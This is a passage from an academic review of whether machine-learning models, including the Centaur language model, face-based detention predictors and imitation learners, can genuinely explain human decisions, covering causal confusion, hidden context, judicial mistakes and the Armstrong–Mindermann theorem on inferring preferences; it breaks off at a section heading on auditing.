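Wang first asks researchers to say exactly what their explanation is about. It might be about how much people care about losses, which rule they follow, what information they look at, how they search through it, how the wording of the choice affects them, or which types of decision-maker make up the population. Otherwise, researchers whose explanation mentions loss aversion, attention and social norms could claim success whichever of the three turned out to matter.

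Researchers should then show that a weaker system could not have produced the same result, such as one that writes its reasons after seeing the choice, repeats textbook psychology, or gives whatever reasons readers find most convincing. The evidence should also suit the claim. For example, eye movements can test a claim about attention but are little help in studying a policy decision recorded in an archive. Finally, researchers should limit their conclusions to the tasks and people they tested. Wang deliberately sets no universal score or threshold.

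Wang's main example is a claim that people's risky choices reflect sensitivity to losses. Researchers could test this by changing the point from which people count gains and losses. In the running example, they could give each person $27 and then offer a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $2 and a 10% chance of gaining $65. The person would still end up with $27, $25 or $92. Anyone who cares only about the final amounts should choose as before, but someone sensitive to losses should now be more likely to keep the $27.

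Suppose the share of people who keep the sure money rises from 60% to 75% (invented figures). A model whose output explained the choices by loss sensitivity should have predicted this rise. A system that writes reasons after the result is known would have produced an explanation whether or not the share rose.

Even this test would not rule out the rival explanation that people keep the $27 simply because they already have it. Wang requires a study to rule out only the rival explanations that its own design makes plausible. That is reasonable, but it lets researchers choose the rivals, and they could pick ones that are easy to rule out.

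Wang's list of useful tests includes swapping a model's reasons and checking whether it recovers a known rule. Zhu and colleagues had run versions of both. Swapping the reasons changed the model's predictions, but the planted reason ranked only about sixth in its texts. By Wang's standard, their model has been shown to predict choices and suggest hypotheses, but not to explain why people chose as they did.

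### The dispute over Centaur

The same issue arises with Centaur, the language model trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, even though it gives no reasons for its predictions. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) reports that the first version of the study, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), claimed to present the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version tempered this claim. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur predicts better than other models and values the collection of data it was trained on.

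Some critics tested whether Centaur, which predicts people's choices well, also behaves like a person in other ways. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it could recall more digits and respond faster than people can. People can usually repeat about seven digits, whereas a language model can copy a much longer list from its prompt. These results are good evidence that Centaur does not share the limits of human memory, but they do not undermine its accuracy in predicting a participant's next choice, which may not require those limits.

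*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a different concern, that Centaur may predict choices without using the task at all. Centaur reads a participant's earlier responses before predicting the next one. If someone has repeated their previous choice nine times out of ten, a model can predict another repetition without using the instructions. According to *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* in The Brighter Side of News, researchers at Zhejiang University have also argued that Centaur probably overfitted its data.

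Researchers can test for a shortcut by removing or changing the instructions. If the new instructions tell participants always to press the first button, a model that uses them should predict the first button, while one that relies on familiar patterns may make the same predictions as before. Centaur's accuracy on new participants does not rule out a shortcut, because those participants did the same experiments as the people in the training data. Its success with magic carpets instead of spaceships is better evidence against one, but only the story had changed, so a pattern learned from the original task could still have worked.

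The spaceship experiment also shows how difficult it is to infer a mental process from behaviour. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally lands on the other one. Suppose the first ship lands on the second ship's planet and finds treasure. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will choose the first ship again, while someone who plans ahead will switch to the second ship, which is more likely to reach that planet. People differ in how much they rely on each strategy. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its choices showed a similar spread, from pure repetition to pure planning.

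*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* accepts that Centaur has access to the necessary information, since its prompt contains the whole history of the session. But it objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by planning ahead. This objection weakens any inference from similar behaviour to a similar process. It does not prove that the processes differ, because a network can learn to do something equivalent to planning without a built-in planner. Researchers would have to examine the inside of the network to find out whether Centaur has learned to do this.

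*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs one task rather than 160, because it always continues a story about someone taking part in an experiment and only the story changes. The paper accepts that such a model may keep getting better at predicting behaviour in experiments, but denies that this leads towards a general theory of cognition. The argument depends heavily on the level of description, since one could equally say that a person at a computer always does one task, looking at a screen and pressing keys. Centaur's single training task is therefore weak evidence about how many processes it has learned.

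Frank and Goodman, of Stanford University, offer a more constructive standard. They think AI models can help to explain human behaviour if researchers train them on roughly as much data as people receive and examine them with careful experiments. Centaur does not meet the first condition, because its underlying language model had already learned from trillions of words, but the critics' tests begin to meet the second.

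Binz and colleagues also make the more modest claim that Centaur could guide the development of theories. Most of these criticisms do not count against that claim. Agrawal and colleagues' network helped them find missing moral rules, although nobody claimed that it worked like a human mind.

### What judges respond to in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, came closer to meeting Wang's demand. They studied decisions about whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. In the United States, a judge usually decides this within a day or two of the arrest. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

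The researchers used records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges detained about 23% of defendants. They trained one model on case records, such as the charge and any earlier convictions, and a neural network on the pixels of the police photographs. They measured accuracy on 9,604 cases that they had not used to train either model. They set aside another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the paper, so that they could not adjust their methods to fit those cases. The main findings on the set-aside cases were similar.

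Using only the photograph, the face network predicted detention surprisingly well. The quarter of defendants it rated most likely to be detained were detained 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences differed by only 4.8 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether the network had merely learned something already known. They accounted for age, sex, race and skin tone, and for other people's ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each defendant looked. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had detained, and the guesses were right only 51.4% of the time. Together, this information explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. After the researchers accounted for it, the network still predicted judges' decisions almost as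 strongly.

To discover what else the network was using, the researchers needed pairs of faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention. They trained an image generator on the police photographs, then gradually changed an artificial face in whatever direction raised or lowered the network's prediction, while keeping it realistic. In one pair, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for one version of the face and 41% for the other. Two real photographs would have differed in too many irrelevant ways. A map of the most important pixels would have helped little, because it can show that the area around the mouth matters but not what about it matters.

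They first tried the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. People picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. This resembles a planted-rule test, but age is much easier to see than whatever affects a judge.

The researchers then showed the detention pairs to 54 people, who guessed which face had the higher predicted probability of detention and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy began near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. Using outsiders helped keep the researchers from reading their own ideas into the images.

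A separate group of 343 people rated the real photographs for grooming, and the better-groomed defendants did have lower predicted chances of detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan then retrained the network on pairs of detained and released defendants with similar grooming and skin tone, and repeated the procedure. This time about 22% of the comments described how full or heavy the face was, and defendants with fuller faces were less likely to be detained.

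The procedure can reveal only features that the image generator can draw and people can put into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that a language model might eventually name the features. The independent ratings would still offer some protection against a plausible name unrelated to the network's predictions.

### From the network to the judges

Both features also predicted what judges actually did. An increase of one standard deviation in grooming went with a detention rate 2.0 percentage points lower, and the same increase in facial fullness with a rate 2.8 points lower. But the features captured only part of what the network had found:

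| Information used to predict detention | AUROC | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and facial fullness | 0.553 | 0.6% |
| Those two, plus demographics, other facial ratings and people's guesses | 0.601 | 2.2% |
| Face network | 0.625 | 3.3% |
| Face network and case records | 0.780 | 11% |

The evidence for grooming is also weaker than for facial fullness. The detention rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for each additional point on the nine-point grooming scale, but this difference fell to 1.0 percentage point, significant only at the 10% level, once the researchers accounted for the other facial features, demographics and guesses. The difference for facial fullness hardly changed.

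A correlation with judges' decisions does not prove that judges respond to either feature. Judges may hear from police, lawyers and relatives, and they see a written account of the arrest that the models did not have. If well-groomed defendants more often have family members who speak for them in court, grooming could predict release without affecting it. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to rule out some other explanations by having people rate the photographs for signs of mental illness and low social status, and by accounting for drug arrests. The correlations remained, but a stranger's impression of a photograph is a poor measure of someone's health or circumstances.

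The face could also be a legitimate clue to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated how strong a clue it would have to be to explain its link to detention. When the face network's prediction rose by 10 percentage points, the actual detention rate rose by about 7.0. When a defendant's estimated risk of another arrest rose by 10 points, the detention rate rose by about 6.1. For risk alone to explain the link, risk would have to rise by 10 × 7.0/6.1 ≈ 11.4 points for every 10-point rise in the face prediction. Among released defendants, it rose by only about 6.1 points.

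The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making errors. This conclusion depends on detained defendants being fairly similar to released ones, since nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have been arrested again if released. Police may also respond to the same facial features when deciding whom to arrest.

Ludwig and Mullainathan ran the closest thing to Woodward's test, an experiment with online participants. They randomly altered artificial faces to look more or less groomed, or fuller or thinner. They paired the faces with randomly assigned charges and criminal records, then asked participants which defendant they would detain. Participants were more likely to detain defendants whose faces looked less groomed or thinner. The effect of grooming was about as large as the effect of moving a defendant up 4 places out of 100 in a ranking by risk, and the effect of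 facial fullness was about as large as moving a defendant up 6 places.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than the court records. A change in grooming could still have altered some related aspect of the face, but it could not have reflected a better lawyer or a more supportive family. However, the participants were not judges, and their answers sent nobody to jail. The experiment shows that these features can influence such decisions, but it remains unproved that they influenced the judges in Mecklenburg County.

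Ludwig and Mullainathan describe some ways to find out. Courts that hold hearings by video could make the defendant's appearance more or less noticeable by varying the size of the image on the screen. Researchers could also arrange for some defendants to tidy up before their hearings.

They also asked 15 people who work in a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Apart from race, none mentioned a defendant's appearance. Even after seeing photographs, few mentioned grooming and only one mentioned anything like a full face. Their answers support the claim that the hypotheses are new, although the group was small. They do not make the hypotheses more likely to be true, since experienced practitioners may have overlooked these features or been right to ignore them.

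### Partial explanations and useful hypotheses

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that their procedure should not have to prove a cause, because finding a hypothesis and testing it require different methods. They add that a hypothesis can be worth having even if later tests refute it. Wang largely agrees, and would credit work like this with proposing a mechanism. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives an example of how such proposals can be useful. Researchers examined games in which an algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and the leading economic models did not. They used what they saw to build a new model, which matched the algorithm and also predicted behaviour well in other games.

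Some researchers would give prediction and stated reasons more credit than Wang does. One view is that prediction is a central scientific achievement, so an opaque but accurate model can be worth more than a clear theory that predicts badly. On another view, explanation is a form of communication that succeeds when it helps someone understand or challenge a decision. Defenders of language models can also point out that people's accounts of their own choices are often unreliable. Wang answers that psychologists do not accept those accounts without further evidence either.

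One can also argue that explanation is a matter of degree. Economists use a measure called completeness which, like the scale in the matrix-game study, runs from 0% for a simple baseline to 100% for the best available predictor. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports a completeness of roughly 30% for one leading theory of how people learn in games.

A similar calculation for the judges would compare how well grooming and facial fullness predict with how well the face network does. The result depends on the score used. The two features capture about 42% of what the network can predict when measured by AUROC with 0.5 as the baseline, (0.553 − 0.5)/(0.625 − 0.5), but only about 18% when measured by variation explained (0.6/3.3). More importantly, completeness measures only prediction, so a theory could be 100% complete and still be wrong about the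 cause.

Woodward's approach also allows for degrees, but on a different scale, where an account explains more if it correctly answers more questions about what would happen if something changed. The court records cannot answer such a question. The experiment with altered faces does answer one for online participants making imaginary decisions, but not yet for judges.

How much this matters depends on how the explanation will be used. A reliable correlation that nobody had noticed is enough to help a researcher decide what to test next. But a defence lawyer deciding whether a client should shave before the hearing needs to know whether grooming affects the judge, because shaving will not help if grooming is only a sign that a defendant has more family support.

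## Whether the explanation names the right context

An explanation of a single decision has to identify the context that determined how the facts affected it. For example, shaving before the hearing might improve a defendant's chances of release if his lawyer presents him as a reliable employee, but hurt them if his lawyer argues that he is too ill for jail. Even a lawyer who knew that grooming matters to judges on average could therefore give bad advice.

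Analysts can calculate how a model's use of a fact depends on its other inputs, and they can search for a context in which the model would favour a different action. Both methods describe only the model, and analysts often cannot tell from records of people's choices whether people respond to the same context.

### How much a fact matters in one context

Westberg and Främling (2021), in *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations*, describe a method called contextual importance and utility, which dates from the 1990s. The analyst keeps all the other inputs as they are, moves one input through its whole range, and notes the lowest and highest outputs, Cmin and Cmax. Then

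CI = (Cmax − Cmin) / (absmax − absmin)

CU = (out − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin)

Here *out* is the model's actual output, and *absmin* and *absmax* are the lowest and highest values it can take in any context (0 and 1 for a probability). Contextual importance (CI) is the share of that range the output could cover in this case if only this input changed. Contextual utility (CU) ranges from 0, when the input's present value favours the action least, to 1, when it favours the action most.

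Westberg and Främling give the example of picking up a football. During a match, the action has high importance and very low utility because the rules forbid it. Among friends in a garden, its importance falls and its utility rises slightly. In their example of buying trousers, sizes that are too large or too small have low utility, but a clown buying trousers for a show would weigh an oversized pair differently.

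The earlier antibiotic example, which uses invented coefficients, illustrates both measures. Suppose creatinine can range from two standard deviations below average to two above. For the patient already on antibiotics, varying creatinine over this range moves the predicted probability between 0.52 and 0.96, so creatinine has a CI of 0.44. Its CU is 0 because her creatinine, two standard deviations above average, is the least favourable value. For the patient who has not had antibiotics, creatinine has a weight of 0, so its CI is 0 and its CU is undefined.

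The results depend on the range of values the analyst allows. For the same treated patient and the same model, letting creatinine vary by four standard deviations either way would raise its CI from 0.44 to 0.81 and its CU from 0 to 0.42. Westberg and Främling recommend the method because, according to some theories of cognition, people similarly adjust what they attend to from one situation to the next, but this resemblance bears only on how plausible the explanations are.

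### The nearest context that would change the decision

An analyst can also ask what would have to be different for another action to be better. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023) answer this in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* for systems that recommend decisions rather than predict people's choices. In their example, a system recommends a midday route across downtown Los Angeles, while a delivery company has been using a more southerly one. The explanation is that the company's route would be best in the early morning.

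The system gives each past record i a weight wᵢ(x) according to its similarity to the present context x. It then recommends the decision z with the lowest weighted cost, Σ wᵢ(x)c(z, yᵢ), where yᵢ stands for the conditions in that record, such as the traffic. A *relative* explanation is a context in which the alternative costs no more than the recommended decision. An *absolute* explanation is a context in which the alternative is the best of all possible decisions. Suppose there are three routes with these travel times in minutes (invented figures):

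| Time of day | Recommended route | Company's route | Third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 a.m. | 28 | 25 | 22 |
| 7 a.m. | 35 | 24 | 26 |

The nearest relative explanation is 10 a.m., when the company's route beats the recommended one but the third route beats both. The nearest absolute explanation is 7 a.m. Every absolute explanation is also a relative one, so the nearest absolute explanation is never closer to the present context than the nearest relative one.

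Sometimes neither exists. If the company's route was slower than the recommended one in every past record, no reweighting of the records can make it faster on average, so nothing in the data supports the company's habit in any context.

The same definitions work for a learned decision model if predicted probability replaces cost. A relative explanation is a context in which the model gives the alternative action at least as high a probability as the action it now predicts, and an absolute explanation is one in which no action has a higher probability than the alternative. With only two actions, the two kinds of explanation are the same. The analyst still has to decide what "nearest" means, for example whether a change from midday to morning is smaller than a change from dry weather to rain. The search covers only contexts that the records describe.

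### When the records omit the cause

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Every day, doctors treat each severe patient with probability 0.9 and each mild patient with probability 0.1, whatever happened the day before. The records list the treatments but not the severity.

Of the patients treated yesterday, 90% are severe, so the share treated today is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Of the patients not treated yesterday, 10% are severe, so the share treated today is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A model fitted to the records will therefore rely heavily on yesterday's treatment. For a patient treated yesterday, that treatment has a CI of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 and a CU of 1. The nearest context in which the model would predict no treatment is one without treatment yesterday.

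Both explanations describe the model accurately but get the doctors' reasoning wrong. If a coin toss had decided who received treatment yesterday, half the patients in each group would be severely ill, and today's treatment rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in both groups. Yesterday's treatment predicts today's only because it indicates how ill the patient is. The same effect could explain the contrast that Deuschel and colleagues found between patients with and without a prescription the day before.

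Testing the model on new patients will not expose the error, because the correlation holds for them too. Longer histories let an analyst reject one false explanation, that doctors simply tend to repeat yesterday's decision. If that were so, the chance of treatment on the third day would be 0.82 after two days of treatment, but it is 0.89. After one day with treatment and one without, in either order, it is 0.5. Longer histories cannot rule out another false explanation, that doctors look at the whole chart and become more willing to treat as the share of treated days rises. With the right numbers, this rule gives exactly the same probabilities as hidden severity for every possible history.

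*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) describes the general problem. If an expert's decisions depend on unrecorded context, the data cannot identify the expert's rule. They can still identify how one situation follows another on average, which is why a model can predict well without the right context.

It also matters whether the decision-maker could see the missing variable, a distinction that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) draws. The doctors in the example can see severity and treat because of it. But suppose a faulty pharmacy computer had cancelled some patients' orders for days at a time without notifying anyone. Yesterday's treatment would again predict today's, but the pattern would not reflect any reason the doctors had.

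### Causal confusion

The false context does more harm when the model makes the decisions itself. Suppose the hospital lets the model choose treatments using its probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. After five days, it will be treating about 46% of mild patients and 54% of severe ones, whereas the doctors treated 10% and 90%. As the model's choices replace the doctors' in the chart, yesterday's treatment becomes a weaker indicator of severity.

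de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in systems that learn to act by copying recorded demonstrations. They describe a car whose camera can see the dashboard as well as the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can predict braking in the recordings very well from the light, but when it drives it will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until it brakes.

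De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of models that learned simple control tasks and video games. These models had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well than models without the extra input, or failed completely. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the held-out demonstrations better than the model without it, but played worse.

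They found the same pattern in another team's results from a realistic driving simulator. Adding the car's recent path to the inputs improved prediction of the held-out demonstrations from 0.989 to 0.834, on a measure where lower is better. But when the models drove in the simulator, the one with the history travelled 145 units and had 6.5 collisions, while the one without it travelled 269 units and had 3.4.

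De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats each input as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant to it, so n inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network to imitate the expert under all of these sets, by hiding random inputs during training and giving the network a record of which inputs are hidden. They then choose between the sets by intervening, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the network's action depends on which set it uses, or by running the network with different sets and comparing the scores. On two control tasks, running the network identified the true causes after tens of trials. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks, but not on the video games.

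This remedy would fail in the hospital. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that de Haan and colleagues assume the inputs include everything the expert used, and that the only unknown is which of them caused the expert's decisions. The hospital's inputs don't include severity. If an analyst correctly removes yesterday's treatment, the model predicts 0.5 for everyone and is right half the time instead of 82% of the time. Anyone who chose between the two models by accuracy would therefore choose the one that uses the false context.

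*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method for imitators that copy the previous action. The method needs only recordings, but it relies on knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading input. That assumption would be risky for antibiotics, since doctors often have good reason to finish a course they have started.

### What the judge saw

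Economists face the problem of missing context when they try to show that experts make mistakes. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studies decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Suppose a judge releases someone whom a statistical model rates as likely to miss the court date. She may have misjudged the risk. But she may have learned something reassuring in the courtroom, or thought that jail would be especially harmful to this defendant. Researchers can't tell which from the outcomes, because they again don't know whether the detained defendants would have appeared in court.

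In the 2022 working paper, Rambachan proves that without further assumptions no pattern of releases can reveal a mistake. If every characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's preferences, or if there are no limits on what the missing outcomes could be, some combination of preferences and private information will always fit the judge's decisions.

A test becomes possible with an assumption and a limit on what the detained defendants could have done if released. The assumption is that certain characteristics affect only the judge's estimate of risk. For example, a researcher might allow a judge to have preferences about race but assume that a defendant's record of missed hearings matters to her only as a sign of risk. The limit is available in New York City because the courts assign cases to judges almost at random.

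An invented example shows how the limit works. A strict judge releases 70% of defendants with short records, and 8% of those released fail to return, which is 5.6% of the whole group. A lenient judge, who is randomly assigned similar defendants, releases 95%, and 10% of those fail to return, which is 9.5% of the group. Even if every defendant the lenient judge detained would have failed to return, the total would be 14.5%. So the strict judge detained at most 14.5 − 5.6 = 8.9% of the group who would have failed to return. Since she detained 30% of the group, the failure rate among those she detained could not have exceeded about 30%.

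Now suppose that 40% of the defendants with long records whom she released failed to return. She has then released people with a failure rate of 40% and detained people of the same race whose rate would have been 30% at most. No private information can justify this, because the 40% is the rate among people she chose to release after hearing everything. A judge who cared only about risk within each race, and judged it correctly, would never release a riskier group than one she detained.

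Rambachan applies tests of this kind to New York City's pretrial decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimates that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. These judges responded too little to the difference between defendants with predictably low and predictably high risk. The estimate depends on the assumption about which characteristics affect judges' preferences. If judges are harsher towards people with long records for reasons other than risk, some of the apparent mistakes may reflect preferences. The method shows that certain decisions would be mistaken whatever the judge saw, but it does not identify the missing context.

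### Goals and errors

Even a complete record of what people saw would leave room for rival explanations. Suppose an analyst knows everything about the woman who takes the sure $27 over the gamble that pays $25 or $92. She may want to be sure of her $26 fare home. Or she may want as much money as possible and underestimate the chance of the large prize. She would then prefer the $27 if she treated the 10% chance of $92 as less than about 3%. Her context explains the choice if she was protecting her fare, but if she misjudged the chance, that error explains it and the fare is irrelevant.

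A new gamble could distinguish between these two accounts. If the large prize were $200 and she treated its 10% chance as 2%, the gamble would seem to be worth 0.98 × 25 + 0.02 × 200 = $28.50, and she would take it. If she needed the fare, she would still take the $27. But if she takes the $27, the analyst can still attribute her choice to an error by proposing a different one, such as that she ignores any prize above $100.

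Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such a move is always available. They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, and represents what the person wants. The planner p represents how the person gets from wants to actions, including every bias and error. Together they produce the policy π, the complete rule for what the person does:

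p(R) = π

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies this equation. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. More observations do not help, because the theorem holds even when we know exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

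The goals are hard to recover even if the person makes no systematic errors. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even if an analyst knows that an expert acts optimally, the analyst can identify the reward only up to an arbitrary amount that depends on the situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability, which always fits the data perfectly. For a severe patient in the hospital, the reward is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for treatment and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for no treatment. These numbers only restate what the doctors did, and they can give wrong predictions when circumstances change.

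### Whether simplicity can decide

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not work here, though scientists usually choose that way between theories that fit equally well. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. They begin with three absurd explanations that fit any policy. One is that the person wants nothing and follows the policy blindly. Another is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what the policy prescribes. The third is that the person wants to do anything except what the policy prescribes, but always picks the action that least satisfies that desire.

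A short program can construct each of these explanations from the policy. Any explanation that fits must be able to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing any sensible explanation also adds very little length. For example, someone who wants money and pursues it fairly well behaves exactly like someone who hates money and is correspondingly bad at avoiding it.

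The remaining step is to show that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and give several arguments for it. A sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's views about which choices are rational differ between cultures, and even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. After centuries of work on rationality, nobody has found a simple way to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

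These arguments are weaker than the theorem. Human behaviour is very complex, so a complicated account of goals and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. A program containing a few real goals and biases might be much shorter than one listing what a person does in every situation. A short program can also contain facts that do not appear in its output, so it proves little that the sensible explanation contains information the policy lacks.

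The reasoning may also prove too much, since one could make a similar case against physics. One could treat the whole history of the universe as its "initial conditions" and leave the laws empty, yet physicists have found useful laws. A defender of Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that physical events may follow simple laws, whereas people may have nothing in their heads that corresponds to a single reward function. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then not divide into goals and errors.

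The objections make it doubtful that simplicity must favour an absurd explanation, but they do not show that simplicity favours the true one. They also do little to rule out an explanation with reversed goals, which is only a few symbols longer. A difference that small can depend on the choice of programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that behaviour cannot supply them. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. The methods described earlier also rely on them. Hüyük and colleagues assume a formula by which doctors revise their beliefs, and Rambachan assumes that some characteristics affect only beliefs about risk. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if the analyst assumes only that a person gradually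 learns to choose well, the choices in general reveal nothing beyond the preferred action in each situation. If the analyst also assumes a specific relation between the value of an action and how often the person picks it, the analyst can put limits on the error in the estimated rewards.

### Experiments that can separate contexts

Once an analyst has narrowed the possibilities to a few specific accounts, new evidence can often decide between them, but records from one context may not be enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI systems that make decisions. It describes a hypothetical medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments work in its present patients and picks the one it expects to do more good. The AI might then have to choose a treatment for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed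 level. If the outcome is either 0 or 1, the records imply only that the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage over the first lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so it could prefer either one. To find out which, someone would have to observe the AI with the new patients or learn more about how it represents the effect of blood pressure.

In the hospital example, randomly assigning yesterday's treatment would show whether it influences today's, but it would mean withholding drugs from severely ill people. A researcher could instead give doctors written cases that state the severity and vary only whether the patient had the drug yesterday. If only severity matters, the doctors will treat about 90% of the severe cases either way. But their decisions would be hypothetical, as in the experiment with altered faces.

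Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, work out when an experiment can reveal a bias that choices alone conceal. Their theory concerns someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. If μ is an option's true success rate, u is the chance that the person perceives a success as a success, and v is the chance that they mistake a failure for one, the success rate they experience is

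ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a person notices only half of all successes and never mistakes a failure for a success. Options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time will seem to this person to succeed 40% and 20% of the time. An unbiased person whose options really succeed 40% and 20% of the time will make choices with exactly the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no analysis of the choices alone can tell the two people apart better than guessing would, however long the record.

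Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. Someone with this bias tends to overlook the failures of an option they trust. If an experimenter makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will eventually give up on it, while the biased person will probably keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures can separate the two as reliably as the experimenter wants, if the person trusts the option strongly enough at the start. The same test can't distinguish the person who misses half of all successes from an unbiased person, because both see forced failures correctly.

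This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Biechy and colleagues fully specify how the two kinds of people they compare learn and choose, which excludes most of the rival explanations the theorem allows. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, so we don't yet know how well the test works on people.

Experimenters can sometimes intervene without questioning the decision-maker. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only a task's starting situation and use the results to hide misleading inputs from an imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a real cause. They tested it on two simulated control tasks, where the starting situation is easy to choose, whereas a hospital cannot choose how ill its patients are when they arrive.

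### Records of deliberation

If the decision-maker could see the missing context, researchers may be able to record some trace of it at the time. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to discourage imitators from relying on irrelevant parts of an image. This could help with the brake light, if drivers seldom look at it before braking. But looking at something does not prove that it influenced the decision, and a doctor's impression of how ill a patient is may not come from any one place in the room.

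Notes written before the decision could help more. If the hospital's notes recorded severity perfectly, adjusting for them would remove all of the apparent effect of yesterday's treatment. Imperfect notes would help much less. If a nurse's note is right about severity 80% of the time, then among patients whose note says "severe", the chance of treatment today is 0.88 after treatment yesterday and 0.35 otherwise. The gap shrinks only from 0.64 to 0.53, so an analyst who adjusted for the recorded severity would still wrongly conclude that yesterday's treatment was the main influence.

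### Differences between decision-makers

Rambachan's use of strict and lenient judges suggests a test for the hospital that requires neither an experiment nor a record of severity. Suppose a rota assigns each patient a different doctor every day, regardless of how ill the patient is. Yesterday, some patients saw a typical doctor, who gives the drug to half of all patients, and others saw a doctor who gives it to 80%. Today, they all see typical doctors.

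If yesterday's treatment raised the chance of treatment today from 0.18 to 0.82, patients who saw the more willing doctor yesterday would have a treatment rate of 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69 today, compared with 0.50 for the others. If severity is the influence instead, both groups would have a rate of 0.50, because the rota gave them the same mix of severe and mild patients.

Economists would call the rota an instrumental variable because it changes yesterday's treatment without being related to severity. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) develops methods for using such variables when a hidden influence affects many successive actions, as severity does here.

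The test can reject yesterday's treatment as the context, but it cannot establish that severity is the right one. It also requires that yesterday's doctor affect today's decision only through the treatment. If a doctor who is more willing to treat also writes more alarming notes, today's doctors may treat those patients more often because of the notes, and the analyst will again mistakenly attribute their decisions to yesterday's treatment.

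## Whether an auditor can tell a true explanation from a false one

A rota of doctors can show that yesterday's treatment did not influence the people in the records, but often only the model's maker can say whether the model relies on it. An auditor checking the maker's answer may have only the maker's records. With more access, she can submit cases to the model, and with more still, she can alter any part of a case and see how the prediction changes.

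Most of the evidence on these tests comes from models that make decisions, such as how urgently a patient needs care, rather than models that predict what people would decide. The tests can also be applied to models that predict people's decisions, because they need only inputs and output probabilities. Their success rates may differ, however, because a model that makes decisions often puts nearly all the probability on one option, while a model of people may correctly assign 60% to one gamble and 40% to the other. Even an explanation that passes every test is true only of the model, and the people may have had other reasons.

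### Records of past predictions

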